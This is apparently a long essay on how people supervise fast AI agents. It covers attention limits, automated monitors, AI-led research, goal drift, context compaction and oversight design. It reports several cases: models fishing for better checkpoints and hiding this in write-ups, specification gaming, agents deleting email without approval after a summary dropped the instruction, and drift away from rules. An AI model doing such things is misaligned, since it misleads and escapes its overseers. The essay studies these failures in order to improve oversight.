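In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose whole staff supervise agents. They conclude that human attention has become the main limit on the agents' output. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked.

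According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the study calculated the six-to-one ratio by comparing the running time of these sessions with the number of employees, each assumed to work 40 hours a week. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that each employee had six agents running at once. It amounts to 240 agent hours per employee each week, which is six agents at a time if all those hours fell within working hours, but an average of 1.4 if they were spread over all 168 hours of the week. The ratio would also be lower if employees worked longer than 40 hours, falling to 4 to 1 at 60 hours.

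*The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports a ratio of 19 agent hours to each human hour in the research departments. Even if the agents ran around the clock, each researcher was running an average of at least 4.5 at a time. These ratios exclude agents that run with no employee directing them. Dominguez notes that with those included, agent hours had already passed human hours in March.

Neither ratio measures interaction time, because the 40 hours include meetings and everything else employees do. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) comes closer by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each one in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. Writing to five agents within the same window counts as ten minutes of interaction, not fifty. This still misses time spent reading without typing, which may be most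 of the work of supervision.

### What does idle time cost?

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in the interactive sessions at Anthropic was spent waiting for a person. Elapsed time includes nights, so if an agent asks a question at 6 p.m. and its user answers at 9 the next morning, the session gains fifteen idle hours. An employee who answered every question within a minute during working hours could still have sessions that were mostly idle.

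The 6-to-1 ratio excludes waits longer than 30 minutes, which suggests that it includes shorter waits in agent hours. The ratio and the 20% figure therefore cover different periods, so 20% of six hours would not equal the time the agents spent computing.

An efficient arrangement can also leave agents idle much of the time. Suppose the person whose agents work for 20 minutes and then need 5 minutes of attention runs 20 agents at once. A full round takes 100 minutes, and each agent works for 20 of those, so the agents are idle 80% of the time. Yet together they produce about a quarter more than five agents would, because the person always has a question to answer. An idle agent uses almost no computing power, so the employer could benefit from this arrangement, though the employee might find it exhausting.

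Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The study reports a large rise in output while the agents were mostly waiting. Engineers contributed code about five times as often as they had some months earlier, although more contributions don't necessarily mean more useful software.

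Waiting is a problem when a job is urgent, or when the user comes back the next day and has to work out what the agent was doing. Faster answers from the user don't help when something else causes the delay. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which agents built 11 features for a phone app, with another agent approving their plans. The model was working for 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest went to running tools, such as tests and builds, and to idle periods between messages. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

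### More than anyone can read

Reading everything that their agents wrote would take even Anthropic's non-technical staff about half of their working week, Wilmers and colleagues estimate. As Hochstein explains, the calculation converts the agents' output into words and assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The results vary widely by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
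|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer could not read all the agents' output even without sleeping. An engineer who set aside four hours a week would read less than 1% of it. Few supervisors need to read everything, just as a reactor operator doesn't need to know every valve position. But the operator can see the valve's effect on a thermometer, while an engineer often has only the agent's own summary of its work.

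The agents also give little help in deciding what to read first. One engineer in the study compared them to children who show as much alarm about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. This makes the queue worse, because the person has to look at each request to find out whether it matters. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, therefore treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas earlier systems organized oversight around commands.

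Employees responded by building tools to track and manage their agents, which the study calls "meta-work". It includes writing specifications for jobs involving many agents and setting up agents to review other agents. Between fall 2025 and spring 2026, meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of the average employee's interactive sessions with Claude. These figures don't measure the share of working time spent managing agents. Someone who spends an afternoon correcting an agent's code is also supervising it, but that session would presumably count as ordinary programming.

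Fan-out includes only machines that work acceptably, so the quality of the output matters as much as the number of agents. According to Dominguez, engineers in the study removed or reversed agent-written code at the same rate as code they had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the software. This is evidence that the agents did not write a lot of obviously bad code. It is weaker evidence about subtle errors, because an engineer has to notice an error before removing it, and nobody had time to read most of what the agents wrote.

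## What changes when the machine also plans and revises goals?

When Anthropic's employees have agents review other agents, they hand over work that was the human supervisor's job in 1984. Agents now also help decide what the machine should do next, which was the supervisor's job too.

Earlier automation left these jobs to people because people had to write the rules that the machine followed. Foster calls following such rules policy execution. A program that keeps a group of servers running applies corrective steps that a developer chose in advance. Even a spacecraft that operates alone for years follows a mission plan whose branches engineers prepared before launch. An AI agent receives a goal in ordinary language, works out a new course of action, and revises it as results come in, which Foster calls policy generation. Albus's driverless vehicles also planned as they went, but engineers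 had modeled the kinds of movement and terrain involved. An agent can plan without such a model, although its permissions, tools and computing power still limit what it can do.

### Who does the supervisor's work?

The reactor operator planned, instructed, monitored, intervened and learned. AI agents now do part of each job.

Planning was one of the last things programmers handed over to AI. Anthropic (2025) reports in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* that design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of its engineers' use of Claude Code in about six months. The engineers kept most high-level design, but many called the boundary between what they delegate and what they keep a "moving target".

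By the middle of 2026, researchers were giving agents whole projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments, but no hints about which approach might work. The agents drew up their own schedules and proposed hypotheses similar to those the human authors had started with.

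The agents could also instruct other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the work. Some products now have this built in. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model has an "ultra mode" that delegates work to subagents. The person writes only the first instruction, and the agent writes the instructions for the subagents. If the agent misunderstands the person's request, every subagent may do its part correctly and still contribute to the wrong result.

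Machines have taken over more of the monitoring than of the other supervisory tasks. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that people at the leading AI companies increasingly use AI both to write tests and to check code. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published in September, describes two other systems that monitor AI agents. One checked more than a billion agent decisions in August before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. The other examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review the 50 or so that rank highest, about one in 2,000, so the ranking largely determines what they see.

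Agents also recover from many of their own errors, which Sheridan and Hennessy would have counted as intervening. When four rented servers kept crashing and restarting during one of the research projects, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Across both projects, the agents overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them, which the researchers had to patch. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed eleven people before the experiment, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

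There is the least evidence about learning. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted the computer to keep a history of the plant's operation so operators could learn from their own and each other's experience. The research agents kept a similar log for their own use, but it covered only one project, so it doesn't show that agents improve from one project to the next.

A slower kind of learning happens when a company trains a new model on more recent data. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that two newly released models had apparently memorized a research paper that wasn't in earlier models' training data. This loop takes months. People used to run all of it, but agents have begun to help with it too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded prompt.

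### When the slow loops speed up

The reactor's two slower loops depended on a person, so going from intervening back to instructing took hours, and going from learning back to planning took weeks. An agent can complete both loops in an afternoon.

One of the research agents put its paper through ten rounds of AI review and revision within its six days. A scientific conference usually takes months to return one round of reviews. The other agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but after five hours it had tried only the first, seen some encouraging results and dropped the other two. It had changed the project's plan before a person supervising it once a day would have checked.

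Fast replanning isn't a problem in itself. Suppose the online shop's agent acts every ten seconds and reconsiders its plan every five minutes, while the owner checks in every four hours. The agent takes 30 actions each time it plans and reconsiders the plan 48 times between the owner's visits. Both ratios are far above the fivefold rule, so the owner could in principle treat the plan as settled.

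That works only if the revisions bring the plan closer to what the owner wants. The reactor's controller could measure how far it was from its target. The shop's agent can measure how far the monthly bill is from its target, but it has no such measure of whether the site is "no worse", so it may settle on a plan the owner would reject.

A slower agent with the same poor judgment would make the same bad plan, but the owner would see the first or second version instead of the forty-eighth. Greater competence reduces how often plans need correcting, but how much the agent has built on a plan by the time someone corrects it depends on its speed.

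### Are people still better at the unexpected?

In 1984 people kept the slow levels because the goals were theirs and because engineers thought people handled nonroutine circumstances far better than any computer. They thought this partly because designers couldn't supply the equations and scoring formulas that computers needed. AI agents can work without them, so that reason no longer holds, though people may still be better for other reasons.

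AI research is a useful test because much of it is nonroutine and several groups measured it in 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much of the work AI does. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

"Led" here means level 4 on a scale that, according to IT之家, runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, where AI works with no human intervention. At level 4, Claude does most of the work from a high-level prompt while people only supervise, so the 26% is work under supervisory control. Claude did not reach level 5 on any of the tasks.

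To get the figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. A model's rating of its own contribution is questionable. The scale also measures who does the work, not how well it turns out or who decided it was worth doing.

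Owen and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, tested whether AI models could invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. For comparison, they used a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal running time, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

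Both models also presented their results as better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Somebody had to check each result by hand, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

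The two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set up also ended badly. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' versions as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1. The agents tended to test their most ambitious idea first, on a small dataset, and abandon it when it failed, so they ended up with their weakest idea. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later named, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

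More speed would not have helped. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and they still had time left when they first said they were finished. The researchers gave them another 24 hours, but the final papers still failed.

Fable 5.1, one of the newer models in the Epoch AI test, made a similar mistake. It had apparently learned the human method from its training data and began to implement it, but abandoned it after several negative experiments, even though the method was known to work.

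These are small studies. One uses a single invention and the other uses two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model doesn't seem to explain them. But models change quickly, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

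Some evidence already points the other way. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition model as fast as possible. (Specification gaming means meeting the wording of a task while defeating its purpose.) Two earlier models mostly made minor adjustments to existing solutions, while Fable introduced new ideas. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar contest and saw no fundamentally new method from any model, but found large differences in how well models chose experiments and interpreted noisy results.

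Anthropic has also tested Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, a quick gain. The article presents this as a test of whether Claude could choose better than the researcher, but a match rate can't show that.

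The newest models still fall short in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Claude can lead a quarter of a company's research even though agents do poorly at research on their own, perhaps because much of AI development consists of improving something that people have already decided to measure. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it depends on open-ended questions. METR spent eleven weeks examining the matter at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

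The estimate of a twofold speedup is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to a summary by Globaia, the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

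The 1984 belief about nonroutine circumstances therefore needs to be divided into two cases. Agents now cope well when something breaks unexpectedly and it's clear what would count as fixing it, as with the crashing servers. A stuck valve is this kind of problem. People did better in these tests when the question was whether the whole approach was wrong. Deciding how much contamination to accept to cool a reactor is closer to the second kind.

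The human advantage in the second kind also depends on time. The experts who graded the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions. A manager who has five minutes to look at an agent's plan may be just as able but knows far less about the problem. A fast agent can therefore remove people's advantage without becoming more competent, by leaving them no time to understand what they are judging.

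### Where does the person go?

A common answer is that the division of labor remains and the person moves up a level. As one engineer in Anthropic's 2025 study put it, "I usually keep the high-level thinking and design." Operators made the same move when they stopped driving each motor of a mechanical arm and began giving it subgoals. Employers seem to expect another such move. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly look for autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. The research experiments also support this view, since the agents handled the engineering but failed at the higher-level decisions.

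The level people move up to keeps shrinking. The Decoder reports that, by Anthropic's account, people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. A few decisions can still matter more than all the others, as when the shop's owner set one goal and the agent ran 400 commands to meet it. But if people hold the top level because they are better at it, they will lose that claim once agents catch up. They keep the claim regardless of the agents' ability if it rests on the goals being theirs, though they still need enough time to see what the agents are doing on their behalf.

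Another engineer in the same study was optimistic in the short term but expected that AI would eventually "end up doing everything". This is the second position, in which the division collapses because no level stays slow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats this outcome as possible. In its most extreme scenario, as The Decoder describes it, AI systems fully develop their successors and only computing power limits the pace.

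The best argument for this position is that none of the supervisor's five functions has proved impossible to automate, and that training new models, the slowest loop, is now partly automated. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

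However, some steps would stay slow even if no person were involved, because the hardware limits their speed. One research agent's last experiment occupied three processors for nine hours, and training a large model takes much longer. These delays don't preserve human control by themselves, because an agent can start other work while it waits, but they leave time in which a person could check the agent's work. The second position also depends on agents becoming competent at the decisions they now get wrong. It is a forecast of a combination of speed and ability that no system had shown in these tests.

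Anthropic argues for a version of the third position, that the division survives only where people impose a pace. It says the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI so that society and safety research can keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on this. Human slowness used to separate the levels without anyone having to arrange it, because the machine couldn't continue until a person had made the next plan. Once agents plan for themselves, somebody has to add the delay deliberately. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, which is a reason to want a pause that others can verify.

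Kirgis and colleagues tried a small version of this. Agents in their trial runs had settled on an approach too soon, so the researchers barred agents in the main experiment from starting to write for the first 48 hours, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. This made one machine's pace depend on another machine's assessment, and exploration didn't improve. The agent that had planned to compare three methods still stopped after five hours.

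A fixed delay also can't supply judgment that the agent lacks, but it can give somebody else time to supply it. The researchers left that agent alone to see what it could do without help. If one of the paper's original authors had read the agent's plan at the end of the fifth hour, they could have written, in under a minute, a sentence telling it to test the other two methods.

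## How far can an agent drift between check-ins?

The research agent that dropped two of its three methods after five hours was still working on the original question. Over a longer run, an agent can also move away from the question itself. This is goal drift, a growing gap between what an agent is pursuing and what a person asked it to pursue. A person can inspect the agent's work and redirect it at each check-in, but the gap can grow between check-ins.

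### Adding up small errors

The following model is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience rather than measured. An agent revises its subgoals n times between check-ins, and each revision moves its aim a little way from what the user wants. Part of this movement is random, with a typical size of σ (sigma), and is equally likely to go either way. The rest is a steady bias b in one direction. For example, an agent that cuts costs might lean slightly toward the cheaper option each time.

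Independent random errors partly cancel out, so after n revisions they typically add up to σ√n. The bias doesn't cancel, so it adds up to bn. With σ = 1, b = 0.1 and one revision every 36 seconds, the totals are:

| Revisions since the last check-in | Time | Random part | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 minutes | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 hour | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 4 hours | 20 | 40 |

The bias in a single revision is a tenth the size of the random error, but the accumulated bias equals the accumulated random error after 100 revisions and is twice as large after 400. Both totals depend on the number of revisions, so if the agent becomes four times as fast, it drifts as much in one hour as it used to in four, and the user has to check in four times as often to keep the drift between check-ins the same.

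Agents also correct themselves. Suppose that at each revision the agent removes a fifth of its current deviation:

next deviation = 0.8 × current deviation + 0.1 + random error

The random part now levels off at 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or about 1.7. The bias levels off at 0.5, where the fifth of it that the agent removes at each revision equals the 0.1 that the revision adds. Both parts get very close to these values within 20 revisions, or 12 minutes, so the agent will typically have drifted about as far after one hour as after ten.

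Even modest self-correction would therefore make long unsupervised runs much safer, provided the agent measures its deviation from the user's actual goal. Suppose instead that it corrects toward its own latest statement of the goal, and that each revision rewrites this statement with the same errors as before. The agent stays within two or three units of the latest statement, but after 400 revisions random error has moved that statement 20 units from the request and bias has moved it 40. The agent is still on course by its own measurements, as the reactor's controller is when the set point creeps. Stronger correction doesn't help, because it only makes the agent follow the wrong statement more closely.

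Restating the goal less often reduces drift. If the agent restates it once every 20 revisions, 400 revisions include 20 restatements, which add about 4.5 units of random error and 2 of bias.

### What summaries leave out

Many agents restate their goals during long jobs. A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. When the record of a job approaches that limit, the software usually has a model summarize the work so far, removes the older record and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), the agent then works from the summary as if it were the full record. The user's instructions are part of that record, so the summary may contain the only version of them that the agent still has. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each later summary starts from an earlier one and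 can only discard more.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her email. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software summarized the session, and a scripted user told the agent to continue.

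In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before the summary, but it did so afterward in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent made unapproved deletions in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it. When the scripted user repeated the instruction right after the summary, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13, so a reminder evidently helps but doesn't guarantee compliance.

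The loss grows as summaries accumulate. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and no solution derived from the original. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the agents had explicit instructions from the software to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

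In the model's terms, these errors are mostly bias, so they don't cancel out as random errors do. A summary can omit a limit but is unlikely to contain a new one that makes up for it, so omissions tend to leave the agent with more freedom than the user gave it.

A user who looks only at results may not notice when a summary drops the rules. For the two models with the longest context windows, scores hardly changed when Salle and colleagues made the software summarize more often. The agent could recover what it was building by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, where summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

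In the program-rebuilding test, the cheating started before the first summary, which is evidence against the idea that agents cheat because they lose the rules. Salle and colleagues suggest that agents may instead lose the rules because they cheat, since an agent that is breaking a rule has little reason to restate it. The inbox experiment is better evidence that losing an instruction changes behavior, because the agent had obeyed the instruction until it was lost.

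Estimates of how many constraints survive summarization also vary widely. Summaries kept 81% of users' constraints in the real coding sessions, but an average of 17% in the wider tests by Wang and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from the test material and the models. Wang and colleagues mostly used small, openly available models and inserted constraints into long, unrelated records.

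The obvious remedy is to keep the original wording of instructions instead of summarizing it. The system in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the user's original task after every summary and replaces only the record of the work. That gives the agent a fixed goal to correct toward, but it doesn't preserve instructions that the user adds later. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any constraints into a separate list and attach the list to every summary. More than 90% of constraints survived, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

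### Agents under pressure

An agent can also drift while the original instruction is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent had a standing instruction either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter of trading. The agent received news stories and stakeholder emails that favored the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

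The drift score compares the agent's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If it put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. After 30 quarters, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent more forcefully that the goal was its "one and only" and that it should ignore the other removed nearly all of the drift.

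Forceful wording was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. In a second test, the agent was instructed to pursue profits temporarily, as a step toward its real goal of low emissions, and then to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it was slow to sell some it already owned. Across all models, failing to undo old decisions was a bigger problem than making new bad ones. A reviewer who looks only at an agent's latest actions would miss this kind of drift.

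Arike and colleagues found that a long stretch of meaningless filler produced much less drift than a long stretch of trading, so distance from the instruction doesn't explain the drift by itself. But when they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behavior, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If they do, the simple model is too optimistic, because it assumes that each error is independent of earlier ones. An agent that copies its past errors could drift faster than bn.

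Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal, even though every model had the correct instruction throughout. When the job also included a long period under a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

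This matters for agents that hand work to other agents, because a reliable agent may inherit a history in which another agent drifted. But the effect depends on the task. Menon and colleagues also had models order the queue in a simulated emergency room, where most of them recovered from the same kind of handover. The models were instructed to put insured patients first and pressured to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave in would count as drifting, even though many people would prefer what it did, because a drift score measures distance from the instruction whether or not the instruction was good.

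### A bias toward the model's own values

In the fund test, the pressure determined which way the agent drifted. A coding experiment suggests that a model's training can also determine this. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve programming tasks in a row, in random order, with a standing rule that favored one value over another. The code included comments with arguments against the rule.

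In one version, the rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check, and the comments described this as insecure. Another model checked for deliberate violations and found none in GPT-5 mini's first tasks, but by the ninth task GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 generally drifted toward security and privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

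Anyone who can edit the code could exploit drift toward security to steer the agent, for example by inventing a security problem. Drift also makes early checks less informative, so a user who found perfect compliance on the first task would have learned little about the ninth.

### Do newer models drift less?

Agents stay on task between check-ins when the goal is clearly stated. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building video games from written specifications, typically over several hours and about a thousand tool calls, with several summaries along the way. A reviewing model sampled actions from each quarter of a run and judged whether they still served the task. For GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, between 96% and 100% of the sampled actions did. Kimi K3's score dipped on the largest games, but the dip came at the start of the run, whereas accumulating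 drift would lower the score towards the end.

These conditions made it easier for the agents to stay on goal. Each specification was 2,500 to 5,100 words long, much more precise than "without making the site worse", and nobody was pressing the agents to do something else. The result shows that long runs don't by themselves make current models lose track of a well-specified goal.

Agents are less reliable at following rules about how to work. The few real violations that Bai and colleagues found were mostly of this kind, such as starting to code when the instruction was only to plan. Process rules were also lost most often in the summaries of Wang and colleagues. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test on long business tasks, every model failed process requirements more often than requirements to protect things from change. Stronger models did better. Claude Opus 5 broke at least one of the two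 kinds of requirement in 4% of runs, compared with 83% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. But many of the instructions that keep a person in control, such as asking before deleting anything, are process rules, and an agent can skip them and still finish the right job.

Richard and colleagues report that newer generations of models aren't reliably safer under pressure, and that researchers haven't agreed on a criterion for goal drift. The studies above measure different things (money invested, rules broken, and actions that serve a task), so their percentages can't be combined into a single trend.

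### Why small steps escape review

Suppose the online shop's owner reviews each new statement of the agent's goal and compares it with the previous one:

1. Cut the bill by 30% without making the site worse.
2. Cut the bill by 30% and keep the site working as customers expect.
3. Cut the bill by 30% and keep pages loading quickly.
4. Cut the bill by 30% and keep the average loading time under two seconds.
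5. Cut the bill by 30% and keep the average loading time under two seconds in normal traffic.

Each version is a reasonable reading of the one before it, and the fourth looks like an improvement because the agent can measure it. But under the fifth, a site that crashes in the Christmas rush counts as a success. The owner would probably reject the fifth version if they saw it next to the first.

In the model, the aim moves by about 1 unit at each revision, from the first to the four-hundredth. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a reviewer who flags any single move larger than 3 units would flag about one revision in 370, almost always because of chance rather than the bias. By revision 400, the aim is typically about 45 units from the request, and anyone who compares the two can see the difference.

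Monitors can overcome this by adding up deviations. Factories have done so since the 1950s with cumulative-sum charts, which reveal a machine that is slightly off in the same direction every time. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes an agent that had to adjust a computer's volume. It finished at the fourth step but continued with plausible-looking confirmation steps. None was odd enough to trigger an alarm on its own, but a monitor that accumulated weak signals raised one at the sixth step.

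Checking what an agent is preparing to do also helps. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), agents under pressure searched for data outside their limits in every run but acted on it in only about one run in seven. A review of completed actions would find almost nothing wrong with an agent that had collected several hundred contacts it was not allowed to approach, even if its next decision could be to write to them. The experiment also supports writing the limits down, since agents broke the rules in 2 of 15 runs when the instructions stated them and in 13 when they didn't.

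Comparing an agent's actions only with its first plan would cause false alarms. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91% in the last quarter of the run, while all of its sampled actions still served the task. Most of the departures came from work approved after the agent wrote the plan. Supervisors should instead compare actions with the original request plus any changes the user has since approved, in a record that the agent can't edit. That still leaves cases where the agent has learned something new and nobody has yet decided whether it justifies a change. According to Richard and colleagues, distinguishing such adaptation from drift is an open challenge.

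### When to check

Under the simple model, a user who can tolerate a typical total deviation of 10 units should check in after about 62 revisions, or 37 minutes. Users don't know σ and b for their own agents, but they can compare the deviation after one hour with the deviation after four. If it about doubles, it is mostly random, and if it quadruples, it is mostly bias. If it stays about the same, the agent is correcting itself toward the right goal and the interval can be longer. At each check-in, the user also has to restore the original goal, because glancing at the work and telling the agent to continue leaves the accumulated deviation in place.

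A fixed interval ignores what has happened recently. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, treat that as the most useful information a supervisor has. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may lead to another mistake. They describe this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate of incidents at time t is

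λ(t) = μ + the sum of φ(t − s) over all earlier incidents at times s

where μ is the rate without any recent incidents and φ is an effect that fades with time. Suppose that μ is one incident per ten hours, and that each incident adds 0.5 per hour, halving every hour. Right after an error the rate is six times its normal level. Three hours later, if nothing else has gone wrong, it is about 1.6 times normal.

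In Yan and colleagues' model, a supervisor decides who is in charge, how carefully to check and how urgently to hand over control. It aims to maximize project quality minus penalties for work, checking, handovers and instability. They trained a computer policy to make these decisions in simulation, and it did better than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout. The policy handed control to the human more readily after a cluster of incidents. During quiet periods, it checked less and handed control back to the AI more readily.

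The best amount of supervision depended heavily on how strongly errors led to more errors. In runs that began with the AI in charge, the person was in control 46% of the time at the standard setting. This share fell to 1% when the effect was half as strong and rose to 74% when it was one and a half times as strong. The person's fixed cost mattered as much. Raising it from 25% below the standard level to 25% above cut the person's share from 76% to 14%.

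A supervisor should check more closely for a while after an error, even if the work looks fine again. In his theory of supervisory sampling, Sheridan also weighed the value of each check against the effort it takes, but here the value changes with the agent's recent record.

The evidence that real errors cluster is encouraging but limited. Yan and colleagues found that recent errors helped predict later ones in logs of coding agents from five software projects. The test sessions contained only 52 incidents, and the labels were provisional, but a second set of 950 test runs gave the same result. The simulation assumes that checking helps and does not test it.

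The model also assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays could let incidents accumulate and make sustained supervision more valuable. The assumption of prompt detection is especially doubtful for goal drift, because an agent can work toward the wrong goal without any command failing. The shop's owner could use errors as a signal for extra checks, but would also need to compare the agent's current goal with the original request at regular intervals, even when nothing seems wrong.

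## What can people still control if they cannot follow each action?

If the agent acts every ten seconds and the shop's owner compares its goal with the original request every four hours, the agent takes about 1,440 actions between comparisons. The owner can't follow them all, but can still control the rules the agent works under, how fast it takes dangerous steps, what an automatic reviewer lets through, and the conditions in which people check the rest.

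### Rules before the agent starts

In anticipatory oversight, a person controls an agent by setting rules, limits and stopping conditions before it acts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use the example of a professor whose agent handles her email. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies and accepts or declines meetings, dozens of items an hour. She would lose most of the benefit of having an agent if she approved each item, but if she only reviewed overall patterns occasionally, she would discover problems only after they had done damage.

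Suppose the professor's agent declines several meetings in one week, each for a sensible reason, such as a full calendar. Students tend to ask at short notice, so an unusually large share of the declined requests come from students she has a duty to supervise. She would object to this pattern even though she might have approved each decision.

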